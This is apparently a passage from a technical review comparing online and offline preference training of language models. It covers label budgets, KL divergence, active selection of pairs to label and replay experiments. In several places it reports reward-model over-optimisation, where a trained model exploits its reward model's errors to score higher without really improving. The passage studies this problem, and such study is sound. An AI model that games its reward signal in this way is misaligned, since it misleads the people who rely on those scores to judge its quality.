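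The offline learner therefore already had the model's own responses and information from the external judge. Online training could add only responses from a more recent version of the model, and these didn't help. This result fits the view that much of the usual online advantage comes from the judge. However, Swamy and colleagues report a case in which refreshing the responses did help, so the Danish result may be due more to the feedback loop that *CroCo* proposes, in which the model learns to exploit the reward model's errors.

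### When related judges train and evaluate

Online training moves a model towards its judge's preferences, including the mistaken ones. If the same judge or a closely related one then evaluates the model, some of those mistakes will count as improvements. An offline model trained on human labels doesn't get this benefit, so the comparison can make online training look better even when it isn't.

Guo and colleagues used Gemini Pro for evaluation to reduce this risk, though it comes from the same company as their PaLM 2 judges. Human raters, who provide a more independent check, agreed that online DPO was better than offline DPO when PaLM 2-L was the judge. With PaLM 2-XS as the judge, they rated the two models' quality almost equally, with averages of 3.41 out of 5 for online and 3.46 for offline, whereas Gemini Pro preferred the offline model in almost two thirds of comparisons. The automatic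 evaluation seems to have overstated the offline model's lead here, so using a related judge doesn't always favour the online method.

Overlap does less harm when both methods learn from the evaluator's labels. In a follow-up experiment by Swamy and colleagues, GPT-4o both supplied the training labels and evaluated the finished models. Offline DPO won 56.8% of comparisons with human-written summaries, and further training on the model's own responses raised this to 65.2%. Both models learned GPT-4o's preferences, directly or through the reward model, so neither had exclusive access to them. But the further training also added updates, and the experiment did not include a second offline epoch for comparison.

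The simulated labeller in the DP3O experiments defines a good response for every method, so it is a reasonable evaluator. Its preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, as the reward model assumes. Human preferences may not, so a reward model trained on them could be a less reliable judge than these results suggest.

*CroCo* shows how much the choice of evaluator can change a result, although it compares offline DPO with the starting model. Its reward model and its main evaluator (Qwen3.6-35B-A3B) both came from the Qwen family. With that evaluator, a 3-billion-parameter model trained with DPO beat its starting model in all seven languages, with win rates from 55.5% to 66.3%. With Magistral-Small, an evaluator from a different company, win rates ranged from 47.4% to 54.9%, and the starting model won more often in English and Danish.

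The Qwen evaluator may have scored responses higher for matching preferences it shares with the related reward model. Magistral-Small may also be the weaker judge, since it chose the better response in 78.9% of test pairs across languages, versus 90.8% for the Qwen evaluator. Human raters, or a judge from an unrelated family that is as accurate as the Qwen evaluator, could help distinguish these explanations.

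## Equal numbers of newly collected labels

A reward model trained on old preferences can rank new responses at almost no expense, but its rankings provide no new evidence about the people whose choices it imitates. To get that evidence, a developer has to pay for each ranking from the target judge, whose preferences the finished model should satisfy. The number of labels is then the natural budget. An offline run collects all its labels on responses from the starting model, while an online run collects them a few at a time on responses from the current model.

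### Curves of performance against labels

Researchers usually plot win rate against the number of labels, with the labels on a logarithmic scale. A single online run provides results for every label budget up to its largest, but offline training needs a separate run for each budget because it collects all its labels before training starts.

A reader can compare two such curves at equal numbers of labels, which gives a difference in win rate, or at equal win rates, which gives a ratio of labels. In a hypothetical example, offline training reaches a win rate of 60% with 20,000 labels and 64% with 200,000, while online training reaches 64% with 20,000. Online training is then 4 points ahead at 20,000 labels, and offline training needs 10 times as many labels to reach 64%.

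The ratio depends heavily on the slope of the offline curve. If the offline win rate had climbed in a straight line to 70% at 200,000 labels, it would have passed 64% at about 50,000, and the same 4-point gap would correspond to a ratio of only 2.5. If it had levelled off at 63%, no number of labels would be enough. A flat curve also magnifies errors in the ratio. In the first example, an error of 2 points in the online win rate would change the ratio from 10 to roughly 3 or 32.

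Each offline point also depends on how long training lasts. In *LIONs*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained a 2-billion-parameter model with DPO on 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 stored pairs. For a fixed number of pairs, performance soon stopped improving as they added updates, and it levelled off higher with the larger datasets. Giving every budget the same number of updates may therefore place some offline points too low.

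### Equal-sized sets of human labels

An early comparison at equal numbers of labels used human judges. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) first compared a model trained on a static dataset with one trained on labels collected in repeated rounds. Crowdworkers preferred the second model, but its dataset was about 20% larger and its training settings were better.

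They then ran a controlled version with two 52-billion-parameter models. One used about 44,000 comparisons from the static dataset, most of them between responses from models without preference training. The other used about 15,000 comparisons from each of three sources: the static dataset, responses selected by rejection sampling (generating several and keeping the one a reward model scores highest), and responses from models already trained with RLHF. For each dataset, they trained a reward model and used it for reinforcement learning with identical settings. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the model trained on the mixture.

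The experiment compares two ways of allocating the same number of labels, and labels on responses from improved models were more useful. It doesn't compare stored responses with new ones, because both models wrote new responses throughout reinforcement learning. The prompts for reinforcement learning came partly from each run's own comparisons, so they also differed between runs. It is unclear whether the newer responses helped because they were better or because the mixture covered a wider range of quality.

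The newer labels were harder to predict. A reward model trained on all the data predicted 74% of held-out choices in the static dataset, 70% in the rejection-sampling data and 67% in the data from RLHF models. The two responses in a pair become harder to tell apart as responses improve. The mixture was the better training set even though many of its labels were probably less certain.

Later rounds of labeling may improve a model less than earlier ones. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) studies the tendency of a language model to score higher on its reward model without really improving. This problem shrank over successive rounds of new labels, but so did the performance gains.

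### 10,000 online samples against 100,000 stored pairs

Yu and colleagues also reported an apparent tenfold saving. They tested chat with a modified version of Arena-Hard, in which GPT-4o compares a model's answers to 500 difficult queries with those of GPT-3.5 Turbo. Their second test, OpenLLM, averages scores on reasoning, mathematics and knowledge.

| Training | Stored pairs | New pairs | Arena-Hard, modified | OpenLLM |
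|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0 | 0 | 8.8 | 54.67 |
| Offline DPO | 10,000 | 0 | 12.7 | 55.31 |
| Offline DPO | 100,000 | 0 | 14.9 | 55.96 |
| Offline, then online DPO | 10,000 | 1,000 | 12.7 | 55.32 |
| Offline, then online DPO | 10,000 | 5,000 | 13.4 | 55.31 |
| Offline, then online DPO | 10,000 | 10,000 | 14.6 | 55.32 |

Online training with 10,000 samples came close to the chat score of offline DPO on 100,000 pairs. But every online run started from the model already trained on 10,000 stored pairs, so the fair comparison is 20,000 pairs against 100,000, a fivefold difference.

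The number of judgements is larger still. For each of 10,000 pairs, the model wrote five responses, 50,000 in total, and a small ranking model called PairRM picked the best and the worst. If people had done the ranking by comparing two responses at a time, finding the best and worst of five could have taken six comparisons per prompt. The online run would then have needed 60,000 new comparisons plus one for each of its 10,000 stored pairs. That total of 70,000 is only 30% less than the 100,000 comparisons needed to label 100,000 stored pairs. These totals are calculated from the set-up and do not appear in the study.

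The scores are also too imprecise to support an exact ratio. With 500 queries and a win rate near 15%, the standard error is about 1.6 points, so even the rise from 12.7 to 14.6 could be partly chance. OpenLLM scores didn't improve with online training. Yu and colleagues think this is because pairs the model writes itself are unlikely to contain knowledge it lacks.

The online runs' prompts may have helped them on the chat test. These prompts all came from UltraFeedback, a collection of general instructions that supplied only 23% of the stored pairs. About two thirds of the stored pairs were human comparisons of dialogue responses or Reddit summaries. The model that generated the new responses stayed fixed during the online stage, so by the usual definition that stage was a second offline stage on newer responses.

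### The 2026 Google DeepMind experiment

*Efficient Exploration at Scale*, published in March 2026, plots performance against the number of labels. Asghari and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma on 200,000 different prompts and kept another 2,000 for tuning and evaluation. A reward model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback simulated the human judge. For each pair of responses, it computed the Bradley–Terry probability of each one winning and drew the winner at random according to those probabilities, so its labels were noisy like human ones. Each labelled prompt received one label.

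All four variants fit a reward model to the labels and use it to train the language model. They differ in which responses receive labels and when:

- Offline RLHF spends every label on the starting model's responses, then trains the language model with a frozen reward model.
- Periodic RLHF pauses after every 400 batches of 64 labels. It trains a new reward model and a new language model from scratch on all the labels so far, and this language model writes the next responses.
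- Online RLHF updates both existing models after every batch of 64 labels.
- Information-directed exploration works like online RLHF but adds an ensemble of 100 small networks to the reward model. The current model writes 16 responses to a prompt, which form 120 possible pairs, and the judge labels the pair on which the networks' predictions vary most.

Performance was the win rate against the starting model on 1,000 unseen prompts, as judged by the same simulator. All the other variants did much better than offline RLHF given the same number of labels. The information-directed variant needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match offline RLHF with 200,000. All the variants learned from the same simulator, which can't reproduce some of the ways real labellers disagree with one another.

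The result may not hold for online DPO. When Asghari and colleagues updated the language model directly from the labels, without a reward model, it did somewhat better than offline RLHF but much worse than their online method. Earlier online algorithms improved for a while and then collapsed. Their online method avoids this by adding a small positive constant to the training signal for every response. The tenfold saving comes from the whole method, including this constant and the choice of pairs.

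### Responses generated for each label

Counting only labels leaves out how much text each variant generates. The counts in the table are calculated from the description of the methods and assume that the offline language model goes through its prompts once, as the numbering of its saved versions implies.

| Variant | Responses written before labelling | Further responses for training the language model | Total per label |
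|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Periodic, after seven periods | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Online | 16 | 16 | 32 |
| Information-directed | 16 | 16 | 32 |

The periodic total grows because each new language model responds to all the earlier prompts again. After $K$ periods, the average is $K+3$ responses per label. The online variant picks two of its 16 responses at random for labelling. For every labelled prompt, it also generates 16 responses to an extra prompt and trains on the highest- and lowest-scored ones without a label from the judge.

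Runs that collect the same number of labels can therefore generate different numbers of responses. At 20,000 labels, an offline run generates 80,000 responses and an information-directed run generates 640,000, eight times as many. The information-directed run also trains its language model on four pairs per label, compared with one in the offline run, and may use twice as many prompts.

To match the performance of an offline run with 200,000 labels and 800,000 generated responses, however, the information-directed run needs less than a tenth of the labels and about 20% fewer responses. Generating more responses in total therefore can't explain the saving in labels, although generating more per label might. The missing experiment is an offline run that also generates 32 responses per label and trains on those its frozen reward model ranks highest and lowest. It would need no additional labels,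 though it would take more computation.

Frequent updates also require many rounds of labelling. Collecting 20,000 labels in batches of 64 takes 313 rounds, while periodic RLHF could collect 200,000 in eight rounds.

### The projected thousandfold gain

The paper's abstract also mentions a 1,000-fold gain, which is an extrapolation. Asghari and colleagues fitted a curve of the form

$$w(n) = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

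to the win rates of the offline and information-directed variants. Here $n$ is the number of labels, $a$ is the number at which the fitted win rate is 50%, and $b$ sets how quickly the remaining losses disappear. According to the fitted curves, the information-directed variant with 1 million labels would match offline RLHF with 1 billion. That is 5,000 times as many labels as the 200,000 in the measured offline result.

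The projection is very sensitive to $b$. Setting the two win rates equal gives

$$n_{\text{off}} = a_{\text{off}}\left(\frac{n_{\text{on}}}{a_{\text{on}}}\right)^{b_{\text{on}}/b_{\text{off}}},$$

so the saving keeps growing whenever $b_{\text{on}}$, the value for the information-directed variant, is larger than $b_{\text{off}}$. For the ratio to rise from 10 at 20,000 labels to 1,000 at 1 million, $b_{\text{on}}$ has to be about 2.2 times $b_{\text{off}}$. If it were 1.8 times as large, the same calculation would give a ratio of about 230.

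The formula also assumes that both methods approach a win rate of 100% as labels accumulate. If the online method levelled off below that, because a 9-billion-parameter model has limited capacity, the ratio would stop growing. If offline RLHF levelled off first, the ratio could exceed 1,000 without the online model being much better. The measured tenfold saving doesn't depend on any of these assumptions.

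### Choosing which pairs to label

Two labels can cost the same but provide very different amounts of information, so the value of a given number of labels depends on how the developer chose the pairs. Asghari and colleagues give an example in which the prompt asks whether a comment about water in food is positive or negative. Their ensemble disagreed least on "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing, and most on "positive" and "Neutral", where a label would show which answer is better. They write that earlier studies of this kind of selection reported two- to fivefold savings on a narrower range of prompts.

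Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue for labelling near-ties. Suppose a reward model estimates the difference between two responses' scores, with a confidence interval around it. If the whole interval lies above zero, the winner is already clear, however wide the interval is. If the interval includes zero, another label could decide the order. Many existing methods consider only the width. Zhao and Jun instead spread the labels so as to minimise the largest value of

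$$\frac{\text{uncertainty about the score difference}}{|\text{true score difference}|}$$

over all pairs, with estimates in place of the unknown true differences. On real preference datasets, this gave more accurate reward models for the same number of labels.

Whether near-ties are worth labeling depends on the goal. Zhao and Jun want the reward model to order every pair correctly, and the closest pairs need the most labels. But misordering two almost equal responses in training does little harm to a language model. For example, deciding between "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." could take many labels without improving the model.

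Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, judge a choice of pairs by the finished model instead. They have the starting model write many responses and let a rule $D$ determine how often the judge labels each possible pair. After DPO on $n$ labels, the trained model $\hat\pi_n$ falls short of the best model $\pi^*$ by at most

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi_n) \le \frac{C}{n}\,\operatorname{tr}\!\big(I\,\Sigma_D^{\dagger}\big),$$

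with high probability once $n$ is large enough. $J$ is the reward minus the KL penalty, and $C$ is a constant. The matrix $I$ records how strongly each change in the parameters affects the model's responses, $\Sigma_D$ records how much the labelled pairs reveal about each change, and $\dagger$ marks a form of inverse. The trace, $\operatorname{tr}$, is large when the labels neglect a change that matters. Han and colleagues also prove a lower limit of the same form.

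In this formula, halving the trace has the same effect as doubling the number of labels. A better choice of pairs would therefore save a roughly constant proportion of the labels at every budget, whereas the thousandfold projection requires that proportion to keep growing. The two are compatible because Han and colleagues take all their responses from the starting model, while Asghari and colleagues take theirs from a model that keeps improving. If the saving does grow, the theory suggests that the changing responses may be the cause.

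In simulations, Han and colleagues found that training worked poorly when the labels compared the responses the starting model was most likely to write. They also trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews with only 175 labels. In one test, they generated two responses to each of 1,000 prompts and chose 175 of the pairs to label. In another, they generated eight responses to each of 175 prompts and chose one pair per prompt. Both methods gave more reward than arbitrary pairs at the same KL divergence. The first works out to about 11 generated responses per label and the second to 8, compared with 2 for arbitrary pairs.

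A developer can also change what the model writes. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) adds a bonus to the DPO objective for responses whose features earlier comparisons have rarely covered. After three rounds of training Llama-3-8B with the same judge, the length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 score was 41.6% with the bonus and 36.1% without it. On prompts like those in training, the bonus raised the win rate less, from 72.5% to 74.1%. Iterative DPO without the bonus gained 10 points on those prompts between the first and third rounds, so collecting further labels on new responses helped more there than the bonus did.

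*Random Is Hard to Beat* compares choosing random pairs of the current model's responses with an active selection method, using the same number of labels for each. The active method looks for prompts with uncertain responses, then picks the pairs with the widest gap between the language model's own implied scores. Across models of up to 7 billion parameters and several judges, it did not consistently improve win rate, and each cycle of selection and training took about 20 times as long. The paper's explanation is that the current model's responses are already so informative that a random pair is good enough.

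The choice of active method may matter as much. A wide gap between implied scores means the model already predicts a clear winner, while Asghari and colleagues looked for pairs whose winner was uncertain and used a separate reward model to measure that uncertainty. *Random Is Hard to Beat* tests only one active method, so it doesn't show that theirs would fail.

Active selection did make training more stable in the most fragile case. When Gemma-2B trained on harmlessness with a safety reward model as judge, random selection lowered its average score on general benchmarks by 9.6 points, with a standard deviation of 15.9 between runs, because some runs collapsed. With active selection, the average barely changed and the standard deviation was 0.4.

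## Equal distance from the starting model, and replay of the online data

An experimenter can also compare the two methods when each has moved the model the same distance from its starting point, regardless of how many pairs each used. Tang and colleagues at Google DeepMind did this in 2024 and found that online training generally produced better responses at the same distance. They then saved every pair from the online runs and trained an offline learner on them in random order. This gave the offline learner all the extra pairs that might have explained the online advantage, but it still performed much worse than online training on most tasks.

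### The 2024 Google DeepMind experiment

The experiment covered four tasks with public preference datasets: summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and Chat Arena, a collection of side-by-side chatbot comparisons. For each task, Tang and colleagues trained an 11-billion-parameter "golden" preference model on the original labels, then replaced those labels with the golden model's choices. A preference model serves the same purpose as a reward model, but reads two responses together and predicts which is better. The golden model stood in for human labellers, so the researchers could check any new response against the preferences they wanted the trained models to satisfy.

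The offline runs trained a 770-million-parameter language model directly on the relabelled pairs. The online runs used the same pairs to train a proxy, a second preference model of 770 million parameters, which then ranked the language model's new responses. Tang and colleagues evaluated saved versions of each model with the golden model, which was not used in these online runs. They used it to compare each version's responses to 2,048 prompts with those of a fixed opponent, which they had trained online using the golden model's judgments.

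Both methods used the IPO loss. Let $\Delta$ be the log ratio of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one, both measured against the starting model. IPO minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\beta\Delta - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2\right].$$

The loss is lowest at $\Delta = 1/(2\beta)$, which is 5 when $\beta = 0.1$. If the gap $\Delta$ grows beyond this target, training narrows it again, so repeating a pair does not widen it without limit as it can under DPO.

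Each online run made 4,000 updates of 32 pairs each, so it trained on 128,000 new pairs. All the online runs used the same hyperparameters. For the offline runs, Tang and colleagues tried three learning rates, three values of $\beta$, and lengths of 4,000 and 20,000 updates. The longer runs trained on 640,000 pairs, counting repeats. The batch sizes and epochs reported for supervised fine-tuning imply that the four datasets held only about 64,000 pairs in total, so a 20,000-update run must have gone through its own dataset more than 10 times.

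### KL divergence as a budget

The KL divergence from the starting model is the average log ratio of the responses that the trained model writes:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

This distance is zero before training and grows as the model comes to favour responses that the starting model rarely wrote. Tang and colleagues print the fraction in its formula upside down, which would make the result negative. The token-by-token calculation in their appendix has the standard form, so the slip probably did not affect their measurements.

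The idea of treating KL divergence from the starting model as a resource that training uses up comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). They studied how far a developer can optimise against an imperfect reward model before the responses get worse. They used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, and trained smaller proxy reward models on most of these labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked its score from the gold model, which was not used in the optimisation.

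The gold score first rose with KL and then fell, even as the proxy's score kept rising. This is over-optimisation, in which the model exploits the proxy's mistakes. With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the gold score under reinforcement learning followed

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the data. The curve peaks at $\log d = a/b - 1$, and a larger proxy gives a smaller $b$ and so a later, higher peak.

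For a single method, KL was a good measure of how far optimisation had gone. Gao and colleagues varied the strength of the KL penalty and found that the gold score depended only on the KL a run had reached, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping early. They warn that this result could depend on the training settings. If it holds, Tang and colleagues were justified in plotting saved models from offline runs with many different settings on one graph of win rate against KL.

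Offline methods also over-optimise, although they are not trained against a separate proxy reward. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the same formula to the win rates of models trained with DPO and similar losses. The formula's error was half that of a simple quadratic curve in KL.

### Results at equal KL

In the Google DeepMind experiment, the win rates of both methods rose and then fell as KL increased. At the same KL, the online models generally won more often. The best online model also beat the best offline model on all four tasks, by a larger margin on summarisation and helpfulness than on harmlessness and Chat Arena.

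The comparison of peaks is the more robust result because it takes the best model each method produced, at any distance, and so doesn't depend on KL being a good measure. The offline method also had more chances to produce a good model, since it was run with many settings and the online method with only one, although that setting came from extensive earlier tuning on summarisation. A developer without a golden model would have to find the peak some other way, and might miss it with either method.

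The starting model also helped the offline runs. Tang and colleagues had fine-tuned it on both the preferred and the rejected response in every pair, so it already wrote text much like the stored responses.

### What equal KL leaves unequal

Two models at the same KL may have used very different resources. Each online run needed 256,000 new responses and 256,000 calls to the proxy, which judged every pair in both orders. The offline runs needed neither. Tang and colleagues say they did not make computation a main factor in the comparison.

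KL also doesn't measure how many labels a method used. When Gao and colleagues trained a proxy of fixed size on more comparisons, the optimised model reached higher gold scores, so a given KL comes with more improvement when the proxy is trained on more labels. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) accordingly treats the KL limit and the number of comparisons as separate quantities, and examines how far a developer should let the model move for a given number of comparisons. In the Google DeepMind experiment, both methods started from the same labelled pairs, so this objection is weaker there than it would be if the two datasets had been collected separately.

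A more serious difficulty is that models can move equally far in different directions. Suppose training makes a model begin every response with a word that the starting model used 1% of the time, and changes nothing else. Its KL is then $\log 100$, or 4.6 nats (the unit of KL with natural logarithms), although its responses are no better. Compare this with rejection sampling from the unchanged model, also called best-of-$n$ when a reward model picks one of $n$ responses. Gao and colleagues give its KL as

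$$\log n - \frac{n-1}{n},$$

which is only 3.6 nats for the best of 100. A verbal habit can therefore use more KL than a strict selection for quality.

Gao and colleagues found a similar mismatch. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-$n$ for the same improvement, but it reached a higher peak gold score. They concluded that KL should not be used to compare the amount of optimisation between algorithms. Online and offline IPO are more alike than those two methods because they share a loss, but they train on different responses and could easily differ in how much KL they use for the same improvement.

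KL also depends on length. The KL of a response is a sum over its tokens, so a model that writes longer responses accumulates more KL for the same change per token. Some researchers divide by length instead. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) compared 66 fine-tuned models with their base models and found a median of 0.40 bits per byte of text. That would be about 139 nats over a 500-byte response, far more than the 10 nats Gao and colleagues reached by choosing the best of 60,000 responses. Figures from different papers are rarely comparable unless they use the same unit and text.

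KL also changes if the two models swap places in the formula, because the average is then over the starting model's responses. This probably matters little at short distances. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) found that penalising either version gave a similar trade-off between reward and KL when an 8-billion-parameter model was trained on mathematics. It suggests that the choice might matter in long runs that move the model much further.

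### How offline training spends its KL

Other measurements by Tang and colleagues suggest why the offline runs improved less at the same KL. A model trained on preference pairs can serve as a classifier by predicting that the response with the higher log ratio is the better one. The offline models classified 60% to 70% of the stored pairs correctly. The online models stayed slightly below 50%, no better than guessing, yet wrote better responses. Among the offline models, classification accuracy correlated only weakly with response quality.

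The probability of the dataset's preferred responses fell during training in every run, and it fell most in the offline runs. In those runs, the probability of the rejected responses fell even more, as can also happen under DPO. The lost probability went to responses outside the dataset, whose quality did not affect the loss. An online run would soon have sampled some of those responses, and the proxy would have ranked them.

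*Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) proposes that offline losses fail to keep the model close to its starting point. A squared loss like IPO's limits log ratios only for the responses in its training pairs, but KL depends on the responses the model would write. For small changes, KL is about half the variance of the log ratio across those responses, as *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) derives. When the current model writes the training pairs, the loss therefore acts on the responses that determine the KL. With stored pairs, the loss can keep the log ratios near their target while the model drifts on other responses.

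### Replaying the online pairs

The online runs still had far more distinct pairs than the offline runs. To test whether this explained the online runs' lead, Tang and colleagues saved the data from each one, including the prompts, both responses and the proxy's labels.

The first replay run used the saved pairs in their original order. This should reproduce the online run exactly, because the starting model, settings and data are the same, and the loss treats responses as fixed text whether or not the model has just written them. In practice, the training statistics stayed within about 0.1% of the online run's for most of training. Slight differences in how the hardware rounded numbers made the gap grow slowly, but the final models performed about equally well.

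All the pairs in this replay existed before training began, so it was an offline run by the usual definition, yet it matched the online run. Generating text during training therefore has no benefit of its own, and the result depends on which pairs the model trains on and when.

The replay was sensitive to small differences in the data. Losing one or two batches when a computer was interrupted, or tokenizing the same text differently, made the learning curves diverge sharply.

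For the main test, Tang and colleagues shuffled the saved pairs. In one pass, the offline learner sees the same 128,000 distinct pairs and labels as the online run, and each pair appears once in both. In the four-arm design, this learner gets as many new pairs as arm C, but they come from the whole history of the online run, rather than only from the starting model as in arm B.

On three of the four tasks, training on the shuffled pairs was little better than ordinary offline training, even with the best of several settings. So neither the larger number of distinct pairs nor the repetition of stored pairs can explain most of the online lead on those tasks. Shuffling pairs only a short way from their original positions did no harm, but performance dropped once they moved far enough. This fits Lanchantin and colleagues' finding that online training kept its benefit when the generating model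 was up to 100 updates out of date.

The shuffle shows that timing matters, but it doesn't settle Swamy and colleagues' question of how a well-timed response helps when its label comes from a proxy trained on the old pairs.

### Where the shuffled pairs were enough

On Chat Arena, the offline learner with shuffled pairs came close to the online run, so the extra pairs may account for most of the online run's lead there. That lead was also one of the smaller ones.

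The result also depended on the loss. Tang and colleagues repeated the experiment with a best-of-two loss, which trains the model to imitate the preferred response and ignores the rejected one. With this loss, shuffled pairs did about as well as online training over the range of KL the runs covered. On Chat Arena, ordinary offline training did slightly better than online training at high KL. Shuffling may therefore hurt largely because a contrastive loss such as IPO lowers the probability of old rejected responses, which the model often no longer writes.

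The third exception was model size. With language models of 3 and 11 billion parameters, the gap between online training and shuffled replay narrowed on two of the three tasks tested. The gap between online and ordinary offline training narrowed more slowly. If the trend continued, a large model might get most of the benefit of online training from a sufficiently varied set of pairs in any order. But the larger models trained with smaller batches and for fewer updates, so their saved data covered a shorter history. The first and last pairs may therefore have been more alike, which could partly explain the narrowing. The experiments also used T5 models, which were not the strongest available even in 2024.

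### Weak responses at the end of training

Shuffling changes the order of response quality as well as the match between the model and its data. An online run starts with weak responses, because the model is still weak, and ends with strong ones. After a uniform shuffle, a quarter of the pairs in the final updates come from the first 1,000 updates of the online run. The model trained on the shuffled data may by then write better responses than either one in such a pair, and training on these early pairs could undo some of its progress.

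Tang and colleagues recognised this and tested whether stronger responses would fix it. They had the final online model write both responses to each prompt and the golden model label them. Offline training on these pairs, for 20,000 updates with a tuned learning rate, improved only slightly on the starting model, so high-quality pairs were evidently not enough.

The likely reason is that the starting model rarely writes such excellent responses, so learning which of two is better helps it little. A shuffled run also starts with data that is too advanced and ends with data that is too basic. About three quarters of the pairs in its first updates come from after the first 1,000 online updates.

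Experiments with other datasets supported the same conclusion. Tang and colleagues built pairs with one response from the starting model and one from an online model after 800 updates. These pairs gave better results than pairs from the online models at 800 and 4,000 updates, although both sets contained a clear difference in quality. The original pairs, which resembled the starting model's own responses, also gave results that were hard to improve on.

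*CroCo* later found a similar effect with stored responses from another model. When the 9-billion-parameter EuroLLM trained on pairs written by aya-3B, its score rose by at most 1.7 points and often stayed flat or fell slightly. Training on its own responses helped much more. The paper attributes this difference to which model wrote the responses, not to their quality. But aya-3B is much smaller than EuroLLM, so quality is hard to rule out as a cause.

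*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* gives a theoretical reason why the order might matter. It proves that, in a simplified setting with large enough batches, each online update makes the model's next responses more informative about the best model. The error then shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds, while a learner restricted to the starting model's responses improves more slowly. The theorem doesn't cover a shuffled set that includes later responses, but the advantage it describes builds up step by step, and shuffling would disrupt that process.

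Replay can't replace online training, because the saved pairs come from a sequence of models that someone must first produce by running the online method. By the time a developer has the data, the better online model is already available. Shuffled replay is useful for finding out why online training works, but any saving has to come from reusing the data for something else.

### The tandem effect

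The replay test adapts an experiment from *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney took the idea from a 1963 psychology study in which two young animals saw the same moving scene, but only the one that controlled the movement developed normal vision.

Ostrovski and colleagues paired two agents learning to play Atari games. The active agent played and learned from its own experience. The passive agent made the same kind of updates on the same batches in the same order, but never chose a move during training. The passive agent generally played much worse, which they called the tandem effect.

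The agents in the Atari experiment started from different random weights, whereas Tang and colleagues used the same starting weights. The Atari experiment therefore broke the match between learner and data by changing the learner while keeping the data in order, and shuffled replay broke it by changing only the order. Replaying the data in the same order from the same starting weights, as in the first test by Tang and colleagues, should produce no tandem effect.

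The passive agent had trouble with actions that the active agent rarely took. Both agents estimated the value of each action and preferred the one with the highest estimate. If the active agent overestimated an action, it tried the action, got a poor result and corrected the estimate. The passive agent could keep the same kind of overestimate indefinitely, because its data seldom included the action. More updates on the same data made the problem worse.

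In another version, both agents began as copies of one trained agent. The active copy stopped learning but kept playing, and the passive copy trained on the new experience. The passive copy's performance fell rapidly in all but the easiest games, so fresh data from a fixed agent was not enough to preserve the skill it started with. In the main experiment, mixing in 10% to 20% of the learner's own experience greatly reduced the tandem effect, and mixing in 50% removed it.

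These results apply only partly to preference training. Atari agents receive true rewards rather than a proxy's labels. IPO also uses a reference model to limit drift, and it doesn't estimate an action's value from estimates of later actions' values, a practice that made the passive agents' errors larger. Tang and colleagues found it notable that a sizeable gap remained without that practice.

*Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the effect outside language models, in agents that learn to predict their surroundings and then practise in their own predictions. Across 31 tasks, it compared an active agent with two offline agents trained on the active agent's data. One replayed the batches in their original order, and the other sampled from all the data at random. Both offline agents generally performed worse than the active one, and the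 drop was especially common for the agent that kept the original order. Replaying the data in order therefore did not prevent the drop when the starting weights differed. An agent that could collect some experience of its own matched the active agent's performance with new interactions equal to 6% of its offline dataset.

The effect can be mild on a simple task. In *NFQ2.0* (2025), a controller learned to swing up and balance a pole on a moving cart. Controllers trained offline on the stored attempts from an online run balanced the pole just as well but swung it up more slowly. They also got worse if training continued too long, so choosing when to stop required testing them on the task.

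### Replay with reasoning models

The closest recent test on language models uses mathematics and logic problems with checkable answers. In *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts*, Sheng, Gu and colleagues (2026) saved every answer that Qwen3 models generated during reinforcement learning runs, 4,096 for each of 1,000 updates. They then trained fresh copies of the starting model on the saved answers.

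Repeating the original updates in the original order failed badly. With a 1.7-billion-parameter model, accuracy on MATH-500 rose at first and then fell almost to zero by update 100. Small numerical differences had separated the replayed model from the one that wrote the answers, and the updates then widened the separation. For a given problem, let $\pi_t$ be the model that wrote the answers, $\pi_t^+$ its distribution over correct answers only, and $\hat\pi$ the replayed model. Apart from a positive factor, each update tries to increase

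$$-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_t^+ \,\|\, \hat\pi) + \mathrm{KL}(\pi_t \,\|\, \hat\pi).$$

The first term draws the replayed model towards the correct answers, while the second pushes it away from the model that wrote them. The second term has no effect while the two models are identical, but it grows once they differ. Tang and colleagues avoided such a collapse in their ordered replay, and they credit this partly to the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

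Sheng and colleagues had much more success when they discarded the rewards and trained the model to imitate all the saved answers, right and wrong. With one imitation update per batch, in the original order, the model's accuracy stayed within about 1 percentage point of the online run's on four benchmarks. The order mattered here too, and shuffling the answers led to a lower final accuracy. In reverse order, accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 57% to 70% in the first 100 updates, while the model imitated the latest answers, then fell back to 57% as it reached the earliest ones. This is direct evidence that training on weak, early responses last can undo progress.

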